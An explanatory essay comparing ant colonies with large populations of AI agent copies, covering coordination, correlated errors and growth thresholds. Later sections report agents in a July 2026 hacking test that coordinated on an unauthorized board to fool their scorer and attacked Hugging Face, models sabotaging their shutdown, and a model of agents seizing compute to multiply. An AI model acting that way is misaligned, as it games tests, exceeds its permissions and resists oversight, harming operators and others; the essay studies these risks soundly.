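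Korb (2008), in *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?*, points out that termites' nearest relatives, the woodroaches, also live inside the wood they eat. Yet only the termites became some of the most abundant animals on Earth. Social life is the obvious explanation, but it's hard to say how much it contributed, because some of the most successful termites also changed their diet. Some termites still spend their lives inside one piece of wood, as woodroaches do, while others go out to collect grass and leaf litter.

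Colony life doesn't always lead to dominance either. *Eusocial climbers* (E.O. Wilson Biodiversity Foundation, 2023) counts only 20 lineages that became eusocial, including three of marine shrimp and two of naked mole-rats. Nobody calls the shrimp or the mole-rats dominant in any of the five senses of the word. Looking only at ants and termites leaves out the eusocial lineages that didn't become dominant.

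Ants had advantages besides coordination. Fayle and Klimes credit ants' success to partnerships with other species and to flexible bodies and diets, as well as to eusociality. According to *Disturbingly Slender Waists* in the London Review of Books, Wilson also gave weight to their life in the soil, where they were the first social predators. Fossils also support a mixed explanation, because ants and termites had queens and workers tens of millions of years before they became common. Social organization was probably necessary for their present biomass, but it wasn't sufficient.

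### Thousands of species against one

The biomass of ants is spread over thousands of species, while humans are a single species. A defender of the argument can justify adding up the biomass of all ants because they share a way of life, and the argument is about how well that way of life has done. But the total doesn't measure how much coordination can achieve, because ant species don't work together, and colonies of the same species usually fight.

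The unit that coordinates is the colony. The biggest driver ant colonies have about 20 million workers. At 4 milligrams each, roughly the average live weight of an ant, they would weigh

$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 4\text{ mg} = 80\text{ kg}$$

or about as much as one person. Supercolonies can be much larger, but their distant nests exchange nothing, so most of their mass isn't coordinated either.

### Biomass and control

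A large biomass doesn't give a species control over others. People have wiped out invasive ants in several places, while no ant colony can decide what happens to people. This difference is partly due to people's ability to understand ants. According to Discover's *E. O. Wilson Says Ants Live in Humanlike Civilizations*, the benefit of a big brain is that it lets people work out what social insects do, and why. For example, poisoned bait works because foragers carry food home and share it, so people who know this can use the ants' cooperation to kill the queen.

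One reply is that human control over ants is weak in practice. Many eradication campaigns fail, and people make no decisions at all about most ants. Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, similarly writes in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them and have no obvious advantage in controlling the environment.

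Grace's example shows that a large brain doesn't guarantee control. But ants don't control animals with large brains, so premise 1 is false in this sense of dominance when ants are compared with humans. Ants do control some animals of about their own size, such as the aphids they tend, which is roughly what Wilson claimed.

### How simple is an ant?

In *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, Feinerman and Korman (2017) argue that single ants are far from simple. Insect brains had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before any insects lived in colonies. Solitary insects already had to find food, build shelters and remember the way home, which are also a colony's main tasks. An ant scouting for a nest assesses the size of the cavity, the width of the entrance and the amount of light, and seems to combine them into a single rating.

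Much of what looks like a colony's intelligence is one ant's knowledge guiding many others. When an ant senses danger, it releases an alarm scent, and its neighbours react as if they had sensed the danger themselves. Likewise, one ant that knows the way home can steer a team of crazy ants hauling a load, because the others go along with its movement.

Some abilities do seem to belong to the group. A team of crazy ants can get a load around an obstacle that no single ant has noticed, and termites build mounds without a plan. Feinerman and Korman point out that even building is hard to classify as a group ability, because a lone insect following the same rules might also produce a structure she has no plan for. Extra workers may only speed up the building. A group may still be able to build more complex structures than a lone insect if its members mark fresh material with a scent that fades.

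Feinerman and Korman suggest an evolutionary reason why colonies rely so much on capable individuals. Simple ways of spreading a problem over many ants often do no better than amplifying what one ant already knows. Better ways probably exist but would be complicated and hard to evolve. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their examples.

Adding members to a group doesn't automatically help. According to Feinerman and Korman, 100 animals that start from one point and wander at random over a grid without communicating usually take almost as long to cover it as a single animal would, largely because they keep searching the same ground. To be more than the sum of its parts, the group would have to cover the grid over 100 times as fast as one animal.

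### Colonies as liquid brains

In *Liquid brains, solid brains* (2019), Ricard Solé, Melanie Moses and Stephanie Forrest distinguish "solid" brains, whose neurons have lasting connections, from "liquid" ones, whose parts move around and have no stable links. They class ant and termite colonies as liquid brains, along with the immune system. *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) quotes Solé and colleagues as saying that in many ways such systems solve complex problems, learn, remember and make decisions.

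Desert ants can start foraging in much the same way that a neuron fires. An ant that has found food runs around the entrance chamber bumping into nestmates. Those that haven't seen the food become less inclined to leave as time passes, so a few chance contacts have no effect. But if the informed ant keeps bumping into them, she can push activity over a threshold, and many ants go out at once. Similarly, a neuron doesn't fire in response to weak or scattered signals, but does when enough of them arrive close together.

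But a solid brain can store memories in its connections. In a model that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982, each neuron $i$ is in a state $s_i$, which is $+1$ if it is on and $-1$ if it is off. To store a pattern of states $x$, the network sets the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = x_i x_j$$

which is positive if the two neurons are in the same state in the pattern and negative if they aren't. Later, each neuron turns on if the total signal from the others, $\sum_j w_{ij}s_j$, is positive, and off if it is negative. If 80 of 100 neurons start in the right state, they outvote the other 20, and the network recovers the whole pattern.

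A network of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 of these connections, but a colony of 1,000 ants has no equivalent, because ants mix freely and, with few exceptions, don't seem to recognize individual nestmates. An ant therefore can't learn to trust one nestmate's signals more than another's.

Colonies also store information in scent trails, the shape of the nest and the memories of single ants. Ants tend to stay in particular parts of the nest, so some pairs meet much more often than others. "Brain" fairly describes how a colony gathers signals and reaches a threshold, but it exaggerates how much information a colony can store and combine. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that covers Solé's work, says it is unclear how far the idea of liquid brains generalizes to other collectives.

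### Who designed the solution?

A colony mostly carries out methods that natural selection produced. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but it uses a method that engineers worked out. Likewise, a *Temnothorax* colony can choose between two nests that no ant has seen before, but its system of recruiting and counting evolved over many generations.

Being a product of natural selection does not make a colony unintelligent, since selection also produced the human brain. But people can invent new methods within a lifetime, and nobody has seen a colony do this. The success of ants is therefore good evidence that selection can build effective systems from small brains if it has enough time, but much weaker evidence that a colony is intelligent enough to deal with a problem unlike any its ancestors faced.

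### Human power also depends on cooperation

People don't succeed alone, though the argument treats humans as the example of what individual intelligence can do. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob's power comes mostly from knowledge other people worked out and passed on, and from systems such as banks and the internet that help strangers coordinate. Grace names the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* as the standard source for this view, though she hadn't read it.

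Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years. It took that many people and that long even with someone as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

This weakens the contrast between clever humans and coordinated ants, but it doesn't make intelligence unimportant. Somebody had to invent each of the things Bob uses, and others had to understand them well enough to copy and improve them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts his book *Superintelligence* from this combination, writing that people think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture far better than any other species. Larger and denser populations then produced more ideas and spread them faster.

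Wilson also thought that humans reached dominance by a different route from ants. In his account, people needed hands that could grip and a large body to support a large brain. They also had to live on land, because making fire is impossible under water. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, an economist's essay that does not put culture first, argues that farming may have been a major transition of its own, one that humans share with some ants and termites.

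Studies of small human groups can partly separate the effects of coordination and intelligence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes research by Anita Woolley and colleagues, who in 2010 gave groups tasks such as visual puzzles, negotiations and games of checkers. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and their performance depended more on how well their members coordinated than on their members' average or highest intelligence. Since every member could already talk and reason, the result suggests that coordination matters a lot among people with those abilities, but not that it could replace them.

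### Substitutes or complements

Organization and intelligence seem to be complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other. This fits the evidence better than the argument's conclusion that organization can substitute for intelligence, so that more of one makes up for less of the other.

Orangutans have large brains but mostly live alone, and they are neither numerous nor widespread. Ants have small brains but coordinate closely, and they have reached a large total biomass and can drive out many animals their own size or larger. Humans have large brains and coordinate closely, and they are the only species that controls others on a large scale. If coordination and intelligence were simple substitutes, orangutans should be about as successful as ants.

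This comparison is rough, because the animals also differ in size, diet and breeding rate, and there is only one species like us. But it fits what happens inside colonies, where coordination mostly spreads and refines what single ants can already do. Organization can partly replace intelligence in repeated tasks that many workers can share, such as gathering food, but there is little sign that it can do so in tasks that require understanding a new problem.

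### Ants and collectives in the debate about AI

Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence resembles an idealized colony. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* says he defines it as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. An ant colony falls far short because it does well in only a few domains. Even companies don't qualify, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, which calls them strong examples of collective intelligence but says Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for something much more powerful.

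Bostrom distinguishes a collective superintelligence from one that thinks faster and from one that thinks better. In her notes on his chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, Grace explains that collectives are best at tasks that split into parts. Ten people looking up the same fact will be only a little faster than one. If each takes four to six minutes, the quickest will still take about four. A person who thought and acted ten times as fast would need about half a minute.

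Grace (2022) argues that if human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and coordination, an AI system slightly smarter than a person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. She adds that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, so a large group of them could still be very powerful. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the case for AI risk avoids them.

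Ants appear in this debate mainly as an example of powerlessness. A common reply to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this reply is wrong about the reason, since ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes, chasing pests or carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day and might sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, much less than a human cleaner charges. Her figures are guesses, but her point doesn't depend on their accuracy.

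People don't hire ants, she argues, because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. If people could tell ants something as simple as "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden", both sides would gain. AI systems can communicate with people, so the comparison fails on this point. But AI may also have less reason to trade with people than people have to trade with ants, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can.

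## What large groups of AI agents have done

Companies now run AI agents in groups of up to 10,000. One such group solved a famous mathematics problem in September 2026. But in controlled tests, small teams of agents often did worse than a single agent given the same amount of computation.

An AI agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the code that runs it (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The harness gives the model a task. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. These last two steps repeat until the task is finished.

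A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers. A company can load it onto as many computers as it can afford and start thousands of agents with the same abilities. Each agent keeps its own record of its inputs and actions, so agents that start out identical soon have different information.

### Votes, managers and message boards

The simplest way to use several agents is to give them all the same task and let them vote on the answer. Suppose each of five agents has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

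$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 68\%$$

If five agents vote independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if the agents are already fairly accurate. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting.

In another common arrangement, one agent acts as a manager. It divides the task, hands the parts to helpers, and checks and combines their work. The checking catches some errors, but everything has to pass through the manager.

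Agents can also talk to each other directly or post on a shared message board. A board works somewhat like an ant scent trail, except that agents can also use it to explain why something matters.

Direct conversation becomes impractical in big groups. Four agents form 6 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million.

### Teams with the same budget as one agent

A team may beat a single agent just because it does more work. Five agents use roughly five times as much computing as one, and one agent with five times the budget might have done equally well. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring the benefit of working together as

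$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

where $\Phi_M$ is the team's performance and $\Phi_S$ is the best that a single agent can do with the same total resources. Collaboration helps only if $\Gamma$ is above 1.

Researchers at Google and MIT ran a large comparison of this kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in teams of up to four. They allowed a team the same total number of reasoning rounds as a single agent. These are the average success rates for a single agent and two of the four team arrangements:

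| Task | One agent | Manager and helpers | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | 28% | 17% |

For a manager with helpers, $\Gamma$ was about 1.8 in financial analysis and 0.5 in planning. A program joined the separate agents' answers together without a vote, so the last column probably understates what independent tries can achieve. Agents that discussed the task with each other did best at web research and office tasks, but beat a single agent by only about 3 percentage points. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents.

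Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effects on the business. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less.

The *Minecraft* tasks mostly consist of steps that depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Assigning the first two jobs was pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and all the agents could already see the inventory. The messages between the agents also used up budget that could have gone into reasoning.

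Teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to match its performance. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results fit this rule only loosely. Discussion among agents improved performance on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 63%, and adding a manager lowered performance on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored 34%. Their full statistical model did better, correctly predicting the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

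The paper also reports that agents working separately amplify errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for agents under a manager. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, but teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

Results from teams of four may not apply to much larger groups. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of copies of one model and found that performance on reasoning questions, such as formal logic, dropped sharply beyond the best team size. Teams could be larger without such a drop on questions that mainly require knowledge. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew, but notes that few studies have examined team size, communication overhead and performance together.

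### A search through DNA databases

A database search is easy to divide among many agents because each can take a different part. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists use to edit genes. One agent working at the same speed would have needed more than two years.

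There is a dispute over how much credit the agents deserve for the discovery. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. Mestre suspected that people had steered the search more than Anthropic implied, but he didn't accuse the company of copying on purpose. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

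If people told the agents where to look, the search is evidence that many agents can work through a lot of data quickly, but weaker evidence about whether they can choose a promising question. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

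OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved, and used a new internal model to try all the open ones. The number of agents grew from roughly 100 to 10,000, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), and they had a proof after about 88 hours. Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

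People directed the work at several points:

1. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. They also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.
3. That result persuaded the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems. They moved agents over from the others and gave them the new solution to build on.
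4. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the "direction" of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents worked out the mathematics, while people decided which problem should get most of the effort and when the groups of agents should share ideas.

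The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, each would have sent about three messages an hour. So they seem to have spent most of their effort on their own reasoning.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

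The Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) but has not announced a decision on the prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, explains that the rules concern broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness and defends the "unhurried" process. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

Credit for the result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI started after information about their work had reached it, and finished with a single prompt. OpenAI says it gave many prompts to many groups of agents. The company denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but says it can't rule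 out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It also acknowledges that the pair were the first to solve a version of the problem without viscosity.

### Agents that organized themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together although the company had meant to keep them apart. Each was taking a test of hacking ability in its own closed-off environment. They shared information on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

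METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR (2026) reports that an agent set up the board on 8 July, the attack began on 11 July, and activity wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message. Redwood Research counted over 70,000 messages and files from the week it studied, or nearly 60 per agent.

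The agents mostly wanted to pass the test. Many had found a way to cheat but believed, wrongly, that the automatic scorer would fail them if it noticed. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access and equipment that the group could share. They joined even though they recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

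Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by volunteering to end their runs early so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Redwood Research says the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them took such risks.

Unlike an ant colony, the group also had something like a leader. One agent with a larger budget took over the work of the agent that had started the board, and then organized a significant part of the research into cheating.

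The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week. An agent's written reasoning may not show everything that influenced its behaviour. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May. The July agents may therefore have learned in training to look for one another, but the investigators didn't examine this.

### How much depends on each agent

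Better coordination doesn't seem to make up for weak agents. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters performed steadily worse as more copies worked together. Models about ten times as large could benefit from working together, up to a point. These models are old, and they were answering academic questions, which are less suited to large groups than foraging is. But if adding agents could make up for low ability, the small models should have gained the most.

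Kim and colleagues likewise found that more capable models did better in every arrangement. After controlling for other factors, they found that the number of agents had no clear effect, though they tested no team larger than four.

It is harder to tell how much of the Navier–Stokes proof was due to the number of agents and how much to the ability of each one. OpenAI had begun training the new model only days earlier and describes its progress in mathematics as a "step change". The company also switched the agents to a further trained version partway through. Nearly 100 of these agents had been enough to solve the easier problem, so each was probably a strong mathematician already. OpenAI hasn't reported what 10,000 copies of an older model could do, or what a few copies of the new one could have done with the same budget.

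Using many agents saved time. A single agent working at the same pace could have needed up to 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. It would also have had to keep track of everything it had tried, whereas separate groups could follow different ideas and share the useful ones.

The July incident is better evidence for coordination itself, because the agents divided up work and took risks for one another without anyone telling them to. But they relied on abilities ants lack. An agent that found the board could read what others had tried, understand the plan and choose a job that still needed doing.

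## How populations of AI copies differ from insect colonies

Most of the limits on an ant colony don't apply to AI copies, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes as one another, and they run on machines that people own. Although they share weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they may have different goals.

| | Ant colony | AI copies | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of each member | Can judge a nest or remember a route | Can write software or prove theorems | Copies |
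| Adding members | Workers grow from eggs | Minutes, if a computer is free | Copies |
| Messages | Scents, touches and food | Text, code and records of past work | Copies |
| Changing the design | Many generations | Months | Copies |
| Supplies | Gathers its own food | Needs chips, electricity and willing owners | Ants |
| Shared interests | Related, but with different genes | Same weights, but different instructions | Unclear |
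| Variety of errors | Scouts differ in genes and experience | Copies often err in the same way | Probably ants |

Ants must coordinate to do most things that a lone ant can't, whereas a single AI copy may be able to do the job alone. This capability also makes AI copies harder to control, because they can understand a rule and look for a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A queen needs years to build up a large colony. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Each copy can start with the original's memories and abilities, whereas when an old forager dies, her colony loses whatever she knew and hadn't passed on. Copies of one model can also pool the changes that training makes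 to their weights, so each learns from what the others did.

The owners of AI copies can redesign them quickly and correct a fault in every copy at once, but a new fault can reach every copy just as fast. New Zealand's Argentine ants may have died out because they were so alike that one infection could kill most of them.

The ants' main advantage over AI copies is that they don't depend on people. A colony turns the food it gathers into new workers, while AI copies rely on chips and power that people supply. People can therefore limit the number of copies, but only if they know what is running and are willing to stop it. Genewein and colleagues say a deliberate slowdown could hold AI back, but they think economic pressure and international rivalry might override it.

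### Do identical weights mean identical goals?

Full sisters in an ant colony have a relatedness of 3/4. Two copies of an AI model have identical weights, so by analogy their relatedness would be 1, the highest possible value. Under Hamilton's rule, each copy should then help the other whenever the benefit to the other is greater than the cost to itself.

Ants help their relatives because natural selection kept the genes of ants that did. AI models instead get their weights from training, which usually rewards a copy for doing its own task well. This doesn't necessarily lead it to help other copies.

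Copies also get different instructions. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an agent's goals come from its instructions and memories as well as its training, so a group of copies may share goals, compete, or do some of each. Some goals refer to the agent itself. A copy trained to be helpful may want to be the one that helps the user, in which case another copy's success would not achieve its goal.

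Some evidence suggests that models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models sometimes sabotaged their own shutdown. These models resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held the only copy of them. They seem to have treated another copy's survival as a partial substitute for their own.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) found that training can change whether a model identifies with its copies. They trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or a single running process. The dialogues contained no preferences or plans. They then described an identical copy running elsewhere and asked each model whether that copy was itself.

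Before the training, fewer than 1% of answers were yes. Afterwards, 70% were yes for models trained to identify with their weights, 80% for those trained to identify with their goal, and none for those trained to identify with one running process. Models trained to identify with their weights also accepted replacement by an identical copy in 74% of answers, up from 47% before training, but accepted replacement by an unrelated model in 18%, down from 58%.

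These were answers to hypothetical questions, so they don't show what the models would do as working agents. But they suggest that solidarity among copies isn't automatic, and that a company could create it by accident in how it teaches a model to describe itself.

Copies can also cooperate without seeing themselves as a single entity. The July agents each had their own test to pass, and a discovery about the scoring could help all of them pass. Their similar rewards were enough to make them work together against their operators' wishes.

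Worker ants police one another when their genetic interests differ. Companies can also have copies of a model check one another's work, but a copy may overlook the mistakes it would have made itself.

### Why a thousand copies may count as ten

Averaging many judgements helps only if their errors differ. Suppose each of $N$ judgements has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

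$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

Independent judgements would give the same variance if there were

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

of them. This is the effective number of independent judgements. It equals $N$ if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For 1,000 copies with an error correlation of 0.1, it is

$$\frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 9.9$$

A million copies would still count as only ten, because the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

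Measured correlations among language models are usually much higher than 0.1. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that can only be worked out roughly, and collected 2.5 million answers. On each question, all copies of a model shared a typical error. Averaging 30 answers from one model removed the random part of the error but not the shared part, and reduced the total error by a median of just 1.7%. When copies discussed their answers, the answers moved much closer to one another but hardly any closer to the truth.

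Using different models helps only partly, because their errors are still correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation among three models' forecasts.

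| Study | Judgements | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 from different models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | 9 from different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The example of 1,000 copies used a correlation at the low end of that range.

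The models in these studies are small or fairly old, but better models won't necessarily have more varied errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that correlations between pairs understated the chance of every model failing at once by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

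The scouts of a *Temnothorax* colony probably make more varied errors than AI copies do, because they differ in genes and experience and many of them visit different nests. *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental, 2026) compares such a colony to a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and can use only some of the available clues at each step, which keeps the trees from all making the same mistakes. The paper describes ants as genetically identical, but nestmates usually aren't, so its model leaves out a source of variety in real colonies. The comparison is mathematical and doesn't settle how strongly real scouts' errors are correlated.

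The formula applies to averaging opinions, not to dividing up work such as a database search. It also matters less when someone can check the answers, because then one right answer is enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a reliable checker could have done much better than the vote. A computer can reliably check a mathematical proof, so large groups of copies are well suited to mathematics.

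Even then, the copies need different ideas to check. Their beliefs can drift apart as they reason, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that copies tended to agree about a case even when they hadn't started from the same piece of reasoning, though they judged it more similarly when they had. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of three agents produced the equivalent of about 3.1 distinct ideas, and groups of seven only about 3.3.

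### A population that grows past a threshold

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that gain computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. In each period, all $N$ agents make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$. A success adds $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one. The population also loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members in each period, so its expected change is

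$$N\,(\kappa\,p(N) - \mu)$$

The population grows if $p(N)$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If every agent worked alone, its chance of success would not depend on the size of the group, so there would be no critical size. But if cooperation makes success more likely, a population may shrink if it is smaller than a critical size and grow if it is larger. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who showed with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish could survive longer in a group than alone.

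Crawley and Tanaka assume that

$$p(N) = 1 - (1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of success for a group of $N_0$ agents that someone has tested, and $\beta$ measures how much cooperation helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.035 and $\mu/\kappa$ is 0.2. The population therefore needs a 20% chance of success to hold steady, which it reaches at

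$$16 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463 \text{ agents}$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.1, the model gives these results:

| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −0.8 |
| 100 | 16% | −2.2 |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +11 |
| 10,000 | 28% | +408 |

A company that tested only 16 of these agents would correctly conclude that a group that small dies out, but it could be badly wrong about a group of 1,000.

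The result depends on several assumptions:

1. The mix of agents stays the same as the population grows.
2. A thousand agents do a thousand times as much useful work as one.
3. Each doubling of that work cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same percentage, about 2.4% in this example.
4. A success lets the whole group expand in proportion to its size.
5. Computing resources don't run out.
6. Agents in a large group are no more likely to be lost than agents in a small one.

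The second assumption is doubtful because copies often repeat one another's work. If useful work rises only as $N^{0.72}$, the threshold in the example goes up from 463 to 1,714. If communication becomes a bottleneck, there may be no threshold, in which case every population shrinks. If crowding makes very large groups less effective, the population may grow only when its size is within a certain range, such as 761 to 2,610 agents in one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples. The last assumption is also doubtful, because people are more likely to notice a large group and shut it down.

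Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim it can predict what real populations will do. They fitted it to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security test and got values of $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.069. As $\beta$ rises across that range, the threshold in the example falls from about 1,800 agents to 88. The test didn't measure whether agents could add to their own numbers. The model still gives companies a good reason to test larger groups in controlled conditions before running them freely.

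### How much can a collective add?

Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AI systems could plausibly become superintelligent even if each member is only about as capable as an average person. They count a group as superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Human organizations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that groups of agents could develop abilities and goals that none of their members has, and compares this to ants building bridges.

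The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that people underestimate AI because they think about how clever one model will be rather than what copying and merging make possible. Its author is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

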